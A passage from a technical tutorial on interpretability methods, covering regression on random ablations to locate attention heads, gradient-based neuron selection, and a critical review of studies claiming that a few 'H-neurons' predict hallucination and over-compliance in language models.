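Jain and colleagues then ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after each ablation, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. One head in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention under all three personas, yet removing it barely changed the output. A probe on attention patterns might well have selected this head. They singled out a head in layer 30 because zeroing its output had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing it with an average. They took this as a sign that the head is specific to sycophancy, but a ratio that high suggests that the average is a good substitute for the head's actual output on each run.

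For the warm persona, they also ablated heads in pairs. Two of the results were:

| Heads in layer 22 | Divergence after removing both | Sum of the separate divergences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |

Removing both head 10 and head 11 changed the output less than removing head 11 alone, which gave a divergence of 0.011, so the two removals seem to offset each other. This doesn't fit Jain and colleagues' description of the heads as backups that can replace each other. Removing either head of a backup pair should do little damage and removing both should do much more, as happens with the name movers.

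Heads 9 and 3 fit the backup pattern better, but the measure can't confirm it. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's output scores. If two heads independently shift those scores by the same amount in the same direction, their joint divergence is four times that of either head, or twice their sum, so the ratio is 2 even though the heads don't interact. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel and the ratio is zero. All six pairs that Jain and colleagues report have ratios between 0.16 and 1.74, so heads that never compensate for each other could have produced all of these ratios.

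The divergence also counts changes in the next word that don't make the reply less sycophantic. A better test for a backup would measure the rate of sycophantic replies and check whether removing head 3 lowers that rate more when head 9 is already missing than when head 9 is in place.

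## Running the regression on ablations instead of natural activity

To avoid selecting components that have no effect on the behaviour, researchers can switch off a random subset of components, score the model on a task, and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of other subsets. Each row of the regression's table records one subset, with a 1 for each component that was off, a 0 for each that was on, and the score in the last column. Because the score is a number and not a yes-or-no label, they fit the linear Lasso instead of its logistic version.

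### What random patterns change

A random number generator chooses the pattern of ablations, so nothing in the prompt or the network can influence it. The experiment also uses the same questions for every pattern, so a topic such as medicine can't make a component's column correlate with the score, as it did in the example of invented citations.

Using ablations also fixes other problems with natural activity. Switching off the unread copy B changes nothing, so its coefficient is zero apart from noise, while the three real causes each get their own coefficient. Component K, which is equally active on every run, now has a column that varies. Two components that always rise and fall together now have independent columns, so the regression can separate their effects given enough ablation patterns.

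Suppose each component is off with probability $q$, independently of the others. For component $j$, an unpenalised regression then estimates

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid j \text{ off}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid j \text{ on}]$$

This is the average effect of switching off $j$ while the other components go on and off at random. When the off-rate $q$ is low, it approaches the effect of switching off $j$ alone. When $q$ is 50%, it is the effect in a network that has lost half its components, which may be very different. A study therefore has to report the off-rate and the kind of ablation along with the coefficients.

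Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used this design with ordinary least squares. For each image, they estimated how much each part of an image classifier contributes to the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. In a network with 22,720 convolution filters, they ran 100,000 ablations, each switching off a random 5% of the filters. Adding up the coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for effects measured one filter at a time. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which switched off 5% of the filters together, as in training. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, because of interactions between filters and errors in the estimates.

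Least squares needs more patterns than components. The Lasso can manage with far fewer, provided that only a few components matter.

### The algorithm of Bair and colleagues

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used the Lasso to find attention heads that a model needs for a particular task. Compressed sensing is a set of techniques for recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. Their procedure has seven steps:

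1. Choose a task and a score, such as accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words.
2. Draw 100 or more random patterns, each switching off a small share of the heads, such as 1%, 2% or 5%.
3. For each pattern, set the outputs of those heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on the 100 problems.
4. Fit the Lasso to the patterns and accuracies, with an intercept for the intact model's accuracy.
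5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other numbers of patterns and other off-rates, ablate each resulting set of five, and keep the setting that lowers accuracy most.
7. Ablate the final five heads and score the model on the full dataset and on unrelated tasks.

Bair and colleagues use a penalty of 0.01 in scikit-learn's *Lasso*, which does not standardise the columns. With uncorrelated columns, a penalty of $\lambda$ moves every coefficient towards zero by up to $\lambda / (q(1-q))$, where $q$ is the off-rate. At an off-rate of 2%, a penalty of 0.01 removes effects below about 0.5 points if accuracy is a percentage, or below 51 points if it is a fraction between 0 and 1. Anyone repeating the procedure therefore needs to check the units.

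The procedure assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that removing several heads has roughly the sum of their separate effects. If removing one head lowers the score by 20 points and removing another lowers it by 10, removing both should lower it by about 30. The regression treats any departure from the sum as noise.

Under these assumptions, compressed-sensing theory suggests that the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the number of important heads and $N$ is the total. With five important heads, going from 1,024 heads to 10,240 raises this quantity by only 43%, while ablating heads one at a time would take ten times as many evaluations. The formula doesn't give the number of evaluations needed for a particular model, and Bair and colleagues treat it as an informal motivation.

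This method needs fewer tests because each one covers many heads. With 1,024 heads and an off-rate of 2%, each pattern switches off about 20 heads. If accuracy doesn't fall, probably none of the 20 matters much. Over 100 patterns, each head is off about twice, so five important heads lower accuracy in about ten patterns. By chance, about nine harmless heads will be off only in those ten patterns, and the regression has to distinguish them from the important ones by the sizes of the drops. With 300 patterns, each head is off about six times, and this overlap becomes very rare.

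Bair and colleagues compare two ways of drawing the patterns. Bernoulli patterns switch off each head independently with a fixed probability. With 100 patterns and a probability of 2%, about 136 of the 1,024 heads are never switched off, so the data contain no information about them. Balanced patterns, which Bair and colleagues call stratified, switch off every head about equally often. They did better than Bernoulli patterns on three of the four tasks in the comparison below and equally well on the fourth.

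### Effects on the target task and on others

Bair and colleagues tested three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads. They measured general ability by average accuracy on four benchmarks of language understanding, reasoning and knowledge. The table gives the range of average drops across the six models after ablating five heads.

| Task | Drop on the task, in points | Drop in general ability, in points |
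|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 22.8–60.5 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 6.9–49.0 | 0.7–3.7 |
| Swearing when asked to | 21.8–80.0 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4–32.7 | 0.5–3.6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the selected heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points, compared with 6.0 for five random heads. This is good evidence for the causal claim about maths. The swearing results are less reliable because they come from only 12 prompts, and in three of the models the drop had a standard deviation of 25 points or more across repetitions.

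The drops in general ability are small partly because Bair and colleagues left some of the heads the regression returned out of their lists. These heads, which they call universal heads and studied separately, affect many tasks. For example, removing one from Llama-3.1-8B lowers maths scores by 81 points and general ability by 38. With such heads excluded, the remaining ones were bound to look more specific.

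The model also chooses between given answers in the four general benchmarks, whereas it has to write one in GSM8K and MBPP. Heads that support long written answers could therefore look specific to maths. A second maths test, Arithmetic, helps to rule this out because it also offers a choice of answers. Ablating the GSM8K heads lowered Arithmetic scores by 60 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 54 in the 3B model, so in those models the heads seem to matter for calculation. In the 1B model, Arithmetic scores fell by only 2 points while GSM8K accuracy fell by 23, so the selected heads there may support something else that GSM8K requires.

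### Comparison with one-by-one ablation

Bair and colleagues compared their method with two simpler searches in Llama-3.1-8B. One-shot search ablates each of the 1,024 heads once and takes the five with the largest effects. Greedy search removes the most important head, retests the rest without it, and repeats until it has five, which takes about 5,120 evaluations. The first four columns of drops come from this comparison, and the last gives the averages they report elsewhere for three runs with balanced patterns.

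| Task | Greedy | One-shot | Bernoulli | Balanced | Balanced, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The Lasso used only 100 to 400 evaluations for these results. But the balanced results in the comparison are better than the three-run average on every task. By those averages, one-shot search found more damaging heads than the Lasso on three of the four tasks.

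The evaluation counts also seem to leave out the search over settings in step 6. The recommended starting values are 100, 200 and 300 patterns, each with three off-rates. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 that one-shot search needs. The method saves time if the researcher already knows a good setting, or if there are so many components that ablating each one even once would take too long.

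Different searches also return different heads. With 100 evaluations, the Lasso's five heads for GSM8K included on average a third of the five that one-shot search found, and with 300 evaluations they included about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of the effect, so the other three have small effects and are hard to rank. Earlier work on arithmetic had found the same two heads by other means, and reported that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The evidence for those two heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the full list of five.

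### Necessary but not sufficient

Bair and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the model performed poorly when they kept the task's heads and switched off most of the others. This is unsurprising, since a model without most of its heads may be unable to process the question. The heads are also not necessary for every problem, since Llama-3.1-8B still solved about 38% of the GSM8K problems without its five maths heads.

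Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites this work as evidence that one to five heads "can suffice" for some capabilities, but Bair and colleagues report the opposite about sufficiency. Quirke also ablated heads directly in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then checked whether a regression on random ablation patterns would find the same ones. He used 256 patterns with 32 heads off, and later added 1,024 patterns with only 8 off to limit general damage. He used a method that adds one component at a time, rather than the Lasso. The regression recovered the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen and the top head for questions about digits in Llama, but it did not recover every set of five heads.

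We can't tell what a head contributes from its causal effect alone. Quirke found five heads in Qwen whose removal damaged calculations with clock times much more than it damaged other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, so the head seemed a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract. He then patched its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control that patched between prompts with the same operation. The patch therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

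### 200 patterns over 1,152 heads

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, applied the method to communication between models. One copy of Qwen3-4B read a question and passed a second copy its cache, the stored keys and values that attention heads use to look up earlier tokens. The researchers drew 200 patterns of heads to switch off, each covering about 5% of the first copy's 1,152 heads, and recorded the second copy's accuracy on 100 questions. Every four heads share one part of the cache, so they summed the regression coefficients within each group of four and ranked the 288 groups. They then kept only the parts of the cache belonging to the highest-ranked groups and set the rest to zero.

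When the second copy could also read the question, keeping ten selected groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, and keeping ten random groups gave 88.4%. With 50 groups, the selected ones gave 87.6% and random ones 60.5%. The ranking is therefore informative, although it made no difference when the second copy received very little of the cache. When the second copy couldn't read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups, so no short list of groups was enough.

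Chen and colleagues warn that 200 measurements are few for estimating 1,152 coefficients. Many coefficients were at or near zero, so tie-breaking could affect which groups they kept. They also fitted the ranking by zeroing head outputs but tested it by zeroing parts of the cache, which is a different intervention. For these reasons, they treat the ranking as a heuristic, not as a measure of each head's separate causal contribution.

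### Two heads that back each other up

Suppose a model is 80% accurate when at least one of two heads is on, and 40% accurate when both are off. Ablating either head alone has no effect, so one-shot search scores each as zero. Greedy search also fails, because it chooses each removal by its immediate effect, and removing the first head has none.

The regression can detect the pair because some patterns switch off both heads. When the first head is off, the second is also off with probability $q$, so accuracy drops by $40q$ points on average, and each head gets a coefficient of $-40q$. The table shows the results for 200 Bernoulli patterns with uncorrelated columns, a penalty of 0.01, and accuracy in percentage points.

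| Off-rate | Coefficient of each head | After the penalty | Expected patterns with both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2% | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.08 |
| 5% | −2 | −1.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | −20 | −20.0 | 50 |

If each head is switched off with 5% probability, a penalty of 0.1 would set both coefficients to zero. Even with a weaker penalty, there is a 61% chance that none of the 200 patterns switches off both heads, in which case the data cannot show the effect of switching them off together. Getting ten patterns with both heads off would take about 4,000 evaluations.

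At 50% the coefficients are large, but every pattern switches off about half of the network, which would be 576 heads in Qwen3-4B. If accuracy is close to zero under every pattern, it can't fall by another 40 points when both heads are off.

A researcher can get around this by restricting the random patterns to a small block of candidates and leaving everything else on. With 20 candidates and an off-rate of 50%, only about ten heads are off at a time, and any given pair is off in a quarter of the patterns. The researcher can add a column for each of the 190 pairs, with a 1 when both heads are off. In the example, the pair's column gets a coefficient of −40 and the two heads' individual columns get zero, apart from shrinkage and noise. All 1,024 heads would form 523,776 pairs, far too many to separate reliably with a few hundred evaluations. The block also has to contain both heads, and the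 researcher may have little idea which heads to include.

Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, an algorithm that estimates interactions. On GSM8K, ProxySPEX found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, using 500 evaluations over the 96 heads of three layers. The Lasso achieved a drop of 41.1 points with 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. That conclusion is reasonable for a task that depends mainly on two heads with large separate effects, but interactions may still matter for other behaviours.

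### Gradients as the alternative

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected individual neurons by gradient. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for different verb forms. The output was the model's score for the right form minus its score for the wrong one. They ranked the neurons by first-order effect on this output, using the difference in activation between the two sentences as the edit. They calculated the gradients with RelP, which replaces the network's non-linear operations with linear approximations around the given sentence. RelP needs one backward pass per sentence pair, whereas the older method they compared it with used ten.

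They selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using 300 pairs for each kind of sentence and tested them on 40 others, with two ablations of the original network. In the first, they fixed every neuron outside the selected set at its average, and the preference for the right verb form stayed almost as strong. In the second, they fixed the selected neurons instead, and the preference almost disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. This is stronger evidence than Bair and colleagues have for their heads, because it covers sufficiency as well as necessity. But the behaviour is a choice between two verb forms in simple sentences, which is much easier to isolate than solving a maths problem.

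In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "Which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A search over attention heads could not have found this neuron.

The methods require very different amounts of computation. With 100 patterns and 100 problems, the method of Bair and colleagues requires the model to write 10,000 solutions to rank about 1,000 heads. The gradient method scored roughly 459,000 neurons with 300 backward passes for each kind of sentence. Randomly ablating units that small can take a great deal of computation. Shah and colleagues used 200,000 random ablations for an image model with 82,944 components.

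Gradients are the better choice when the candidates are neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents and the behaviour can be measured as a preference between known next tokens. Regression on ablations is better when the score depends on a complete answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. It is most practical for a few hundred or a few thousand components, and it measures the effect of switching a component off completely, which a gradient only estimates.

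Neither method reliably finds components that back each other up. If either of two heads is enough by itself, a small change to one barely affects the output, so its gradient is also close to zero.

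## Neurons linked to hallucination, a case judged from start to finish

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. They called these H-neurons and reported that amplifying them makes the model more likely to accept false premises and harmful requests. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study, so we can compare its claims with independent results.

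### Choosing the questions and the tokens

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They had the model answer each question ten times with random sampling and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They left out questions it declined to answer. This gave them 1,000 consistently right answers and 1,000 consistently wrong ones.

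The filter removes answers that were right or wrong by luck, but it also leaves different questions in the two classes. A model probably gets questions about famous people right every time and questions about obscure people wrong every time. A neuron that responds to obscure names would then predict the label well, even if it doesn't help cause the error. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would prevent this, but the filter discards the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

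GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as the name in "The author was Jane Austen". For each neuron, Gao and colleagues averaged one measure separately over the answer tokens and over all the other tokens, which keeps filler words from diluting the signal. But the recording covers the answer itself, so once the model has written the first token of a wrong name, later activity may be a reaction to that token.

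### CETT and the labels

The measure, called CETT, is the size of a neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its layer:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ is the vector of weights that carries it into the layer's output, and $h_t$ is the combined output of all the neurons in the layer. The double bars mean vector length. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a weight vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2 to the layer's output. If that output has length 40, the neuron's CETT is 2/40, or 0.05.

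An activation of −4 also gives 0.05, because a length is never negative. The values in a layer need not add up to 1, since contributions can cancel. All the neurons in a layer share a denominator, so their values tend to rise together when the layer's total output is small. Part of the correlation between columns therefore comes from the measure itself. CETT measures only the size of a neuron's contribution, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of causal efficacy.

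Each response gives the regression two rows, one for the answer tokens and one for the rest, so 2,000 responses make 4,000 rows. According to the study's text, only the answer rows of wrong responses get the label 1. Gao and colleagues wanted this to exclude neurons that are active on any answer, right or wrong, but it doesn't fully do so. If a neuron is active on every answer and nowhere else, half of the rows where it is active have the label 1, and none of the other rows do. The regression can therefore reduce its loss by giving this neuron a positive coefficient, even though the neuron's activity doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

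The printed equation for the labels contradicts the text by assigning 1 to answers in faithful responses and 0 to those in hallucinated ones. A sentence in the methods also describes the neurons as more active on faithful outputs. If the code followed the equation, neurons with positive coefficients would indicate correct answers, and silencing them should make the model worse. The equation is probably a misprint, because Gao and colleagues treat the probe's output as the probability of a hallucination, but anyone repeating the study should check the labels in the code.

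### A penalty chosen partly by intervention

Gao and colleagues fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression and kept the neurons with positive coefficients. They chose $C$ to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out responses and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

Suppose one setting gives a probe accuracy of 80% and a suppressed-model score of 60%, while another gives 78% and 64%. The researchers would choose the second, although its probe is less accurate. Choosing this way is sensible for finding neurons that an engineer can suppress without ruining the model. But the suppressed model's TriviaQA score is then no longer an independent test, because the researchers chose the neurons partly for that score. Their sycophancy test also includes TriviaQA questions, so it may not be entirely independent either.

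### Detection in six models

Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open (general-knowledge questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and questions about invented entities. They sampled one answer to each test question, which makes the test harder than the training task, in which the model had answered each question the same way ten times.

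The selected neurons predicted hallucinations better than random neurons did, with one exception. For Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, accuracy was 43.1% with the selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones. A probe that mainly detects obscure subjects would do poorly on this test, because none of the entities appear in the model's training data. But the selected neurons were better predictors than random ones in the other five models, so obscurity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

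*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the detection step on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. For MedGemma, it was lower on all three, at 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

Cavus and colleagues also claim to exceed the original gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two kinds of gap measure different things. The original gaps, which they put at about 15 points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open, are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Their own gaps are the AUROC minus 0.5. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of 0.811 gives a gap of 0.311, but the same probe's balanced accuracy is 0.712, only 0.212 above guessing. The gap over random neurons would be smaller still if those neurons predict better than chance. Cavus and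 colleagues also list a gap of 0.404 for a rerun with an AUROC of 0.820, which seems to be wrong, since 0.820 minus 0.5 is 0.320.

An unreviewed online replication also supports the detection claim. According to *Current results*, an L1 fit on Gemma 3 4B gave positive coefficients to 38 of the model's 348,160 neurons. The resulting probe classified 76.5% of 780 test answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.843. The test and training data shared no questions.

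### Does the probe work on other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1-penalised probes on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in the others. Transfer was best between science and law, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination doesn't have a single neural signature.

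Many of their tasks are classifications, such as judging the sentiment of a financial sentence or whether code has a security flaw. A wrong answer on such a task doesn't necessarily mean the model invented something. The errors may also be concentrated in one answer. Suppose a model labels too much code as vulnerable, so most of its mistakes are wrong "yes" answers. Neurons that are active when it answers "yes" would then predict mistakes on this task, but correct answers on a task where the model answers "no" too often. This could explain why some probes did much worse than chance on a new domain. For Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement.

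Cavus and colleagues compared datasets that are more alike. All six of their transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open beat chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. A probe trained on TriviaQA did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA. The BioASQ probe ranked answers from the other two datasets better than chance, but its balanced accuracy on them was about 50%, so its decision threshold was useless there. Someone who wants to detect hallucinations in a new subject would have to set the threshold again, even if the ranking carries over.

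Gao and colleagues also applied their probes to the base version of each model, which had been pre-trained but not instruction-tuned. The probes beat chance in all six models. Instruction tuning had also changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of most neurons, especially in Mistral-Small. Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons emerge during pre-training. The results do suggest that the predictive signal existed before instruction tuning, but a signal for obscure subjects would presumably have existed by then too.

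### Scaling the neurons

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They show that a neuron's CETT grows almost in proportion to $\alpha$, because one neuron hardly changes the layer's total. In the earlier example, tripling the activation would raise the CETT from 0.05 to between 0.136 and 0.167. This calculation scales one neuron at a time, but the experiment scales all the H-neurons together, so changes in early layers also alter the activations in later ones.

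They then measured how often the model complied on four tests:

| Test | What counts as compliance | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question with a false premise without correcting it | GPT-4o |
| FaithEval | Adopting false information supplied in the prompt | A rule-based parser |
| Sycophancy | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one after the user doubts it | A parser, with GPT-4o as a fallback |
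| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information in reply to a disguised request | GPT-4o |

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the prompt at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model invents an answer to comply with the question. They add that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

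The labels don't rule out another explanation. If some of the selected neurons are active on every answer, tripling their activations might make the model more likely to answer questions in general, including ones it should reject. That would raise compliance even if the neurons had no special link to false statements.

Scaling the neurons could also have damaged the model's general abilities. A model that reasons worse will miss more false premises on FalseQA and abandon more correct answers on the sycophancy test. The description of the interventions includes no control that scales random neurons in the same way, so those results alone can't distinguish over-compliance from general damage.

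### A random-neuron control for over-compliance

The replication on Gemma 3 4B includes this control for two of the tests. *Current results* reports that, on 1,000 FaithEval questions, compliance rose by 2.09 percentage points for each unit of $\alpha$ when the 38 H-neurons were scaled. For random sets of 38 neurons, the average rise was 0.02 points, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.16. Another page of the replication, *Progress*, reports that compliance rose by a total of 6.3 points on FaithEval (95% interval 4.2 to 8.5) and 4.8 on FalseQA (1.3 to 8.3) between silencing the H-neurons and tripling them. The replication used eight random seeds for the FaithEval control and three for the FalseQA control, and the random sets had no clear effect on either test.

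So the effect doesn't come from disturbing just any 38 neurons. But nothing in the replication's account suggests that the random sets were matched to the H-neurons for average CETT, so tripling the random sets may have been a much smaller disturbance.

The effect is also narrow. On FaithEval, 862 of the 1,000 answers stayed compliant or stayed resistant at every scaling factor. Of the 138 that changed, about two-thirds moved from resisting the false information to adopting it, and about a quarter moved the other way. H-neurons therefore seem to change the outcome in borderline cases rather than control how compliant the model is in general.

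Scaling also changed the format of the answers. The prompt asked for the exact text of an answer, but the parser looked for a letter. Increasing the neurons' activations from zero to three times their normal value raised the number of answers the parser couldn't read from 9 to 150. Matching answers by their text recovered 140 of these and raised the measured compliance rate from 63.6% to 72.1%. Gao and colleagues also used a rule-based parser for FaithEval, so it would be worth checking how many answers it failed to read.

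The jailbreak result held up less well. Gao and colleagues limited each reply to 256 tokens. Under the same limit, harmful replies in the replication rose by 6.2 points between silencing and tripling, but with a limit of 5,000 tokens they rose by 3.0 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 7.2. The result also depended on which automatic judge was used. Harmful replies increased clearly per unit of scaling with one judge (2.30 points) and hardly at all with a later version of it (0.46), although the later version did class more replies as giving substantial help.

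In the same model, a probe on sparse-autoencoder latents detected hallucinations as well as the H-neurons did, with an AUROC of 0.848. But scaling those latents had essentially no effect on compliance, according to the replication's summary page, *Core story*.

### Is the list of neurons unique?

Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for studies that claim to have found the neurons behind a behaviour. Three of them concern the selected set itself. For each selected neuron, they looked for an unselected one with a correlation stronger than 0.7. They refitted the probe on five resampled training sets and computed the average Jaccard overlap. They also fitted a probe with a squared (L2) penalty, took as many of its top neurons as the L1 fit had selected, and counted how many appeared in both lists. The results for Gemma 3 4B were:

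| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Overlap between resampled fits | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a partner with which they correlate above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 is well above the highest that chance would produce with 2,000 rows, although Cavus and colleagues had fewer rows after filtering. It would be more useful to know what share of randomly chosen neurons have such a partner. If most do, which is possible given CETT's shared denominators, the 19 are not unusual. Predicting the same label also makes neurons correlate, and this effect should be strongest on BioASQ, where detection was nearly perfect. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so they are not fully interchangeable.

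The resampling results are more direct evidence. An overlap of 0.47 means two sets of ten have about six neurons in common, so roughly four of the ten depend on which questions are in the sample. On BioASQ, about six or seven of the eight stay the same. Vaddi and Vaddi obtained a similar average, 0.467, by changing only the random seed. A fully converged L1 fit on identical data should return the same neurons every time, so either the seed changed the training questions or the solver stopped too early. Vaddi and Vaddi take the overlap as confirmation of a real signal, which is reasonable, but the overlap is too low to support claims about individual neurons.

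The comparison with the squared penalty adds less than it seems to. Low agreement is expected because the selected neurons have correlated partners. The cut-off is also so strict that, on NQ-Open, a neuron ranked fifth out of 348,160 would count as a disagreement.

The replication's strongest neuron shows why agreement between fits matters. Neuron 4288 in layer 20 had a coefficient of 12.17, and the next largest was 7.39. When the replication weakened the penalty by raising $C$ from 1 to 3, the number of neurons with positive coefficients grew from 38 to 219. *Anchor 1 appendix*, the page about this neuron, reports that neuron 4288 fell to fifth place. By itself it had an AUROC of only 0.590, and the fit didn't select it for most of the nine penalties the replication tried.

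Cavus and colleagues used $C = 1$ on the same model and selected only nine or ten neurons for TriviaQA, even though they counted both positive and negative coefficients. One likely reason is that their filter left fewer training examples, which makes the same $C$ stricter. The number of H-neurons identified in a model therefore depends heavily on the researcher's choices.

### Neurons shared between datasets

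The remaining check on selection compares the lists from different datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none, so no neuron appears in all three.

Cavus and colleagues call both non-empty overlaps significant. They calculated how likely each overlap would be if the regression had picked neurons at random from all 348,160. For lists of ten and four, the probability of sharing at least one neuron is about $10 \times 4 / 348{,}160$, or 1 in 9,000, so almost any shared neuron counts as significant.

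But an L1 fit favours neurons whose measured values vary a lot and whose activity follows the difficulty of the question or some other common property, so it doesn't pick at random from the whole network. If only 1,000 neurons had a realistic chance of being selected, the probability that the lists of ten and four share a neuron would be about 4%, which is weak evidence after several comparisons. The probability that the lists of ten and eight share four neurons would still be below one in a million. The overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ is therefore real, but the single neuron shared with NQ-Open may mean very little.

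Cavus and colleagues also found three neurons common to Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also among the four shared by Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists, which makes it their strongest candidate for a shared mechanism. However, MedGemma is a fine-tuned relative of Gemma, so an overlap between them is less surprising than one between unrelated models would be. Cavus and colleagues did not ablate any of the candidates separately.

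The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists have no neuron in common, yet each probe can rank the other dataset's answers better than chance. This suggests that the differences between lists don't reflect entirely separate mechanisms. The neurons on the two lists probably carry some of the same information.

### What suppression does to wrong answers

If H-neurons produce false answers, silencing them should reduce false answers. Cavus and colleagues tried silencing their selected neurons and, separately, doubling their activity. They compared the results with those from doing the same to random neurons in the same layers, using 500 held-out questions and five random seeds. The table gives the share of correct answers.

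| Model and dataset | Unaltered | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret this as confirming that the selected neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't. But in Gemma, altering the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones, so only 1.0 point, or about five questions in 500, is specific to the selection. The statistical test compared the selected neurons with the unaltered model, not with the random neurons, so it provides no evidence that this difference is more than chance. In MedGemma, altering the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop they attribute to the selected ones.

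The reported p-value for MedGemma, 0.026, also needs an explanation. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions in 500. Even if no question changed in the opposite direction, an exact test would give a p-value of at least 0.06. Cavus and colleagues presumably pooled the five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, the test treats repeated answers to one question as independent cases.

Another problem is that silencing the neurons lowered accuracy, which should have risen if they caused errors. Doubling them also lowered accuracy, in both models. We would expect both results if any disturbance slightly lowers accuracy.

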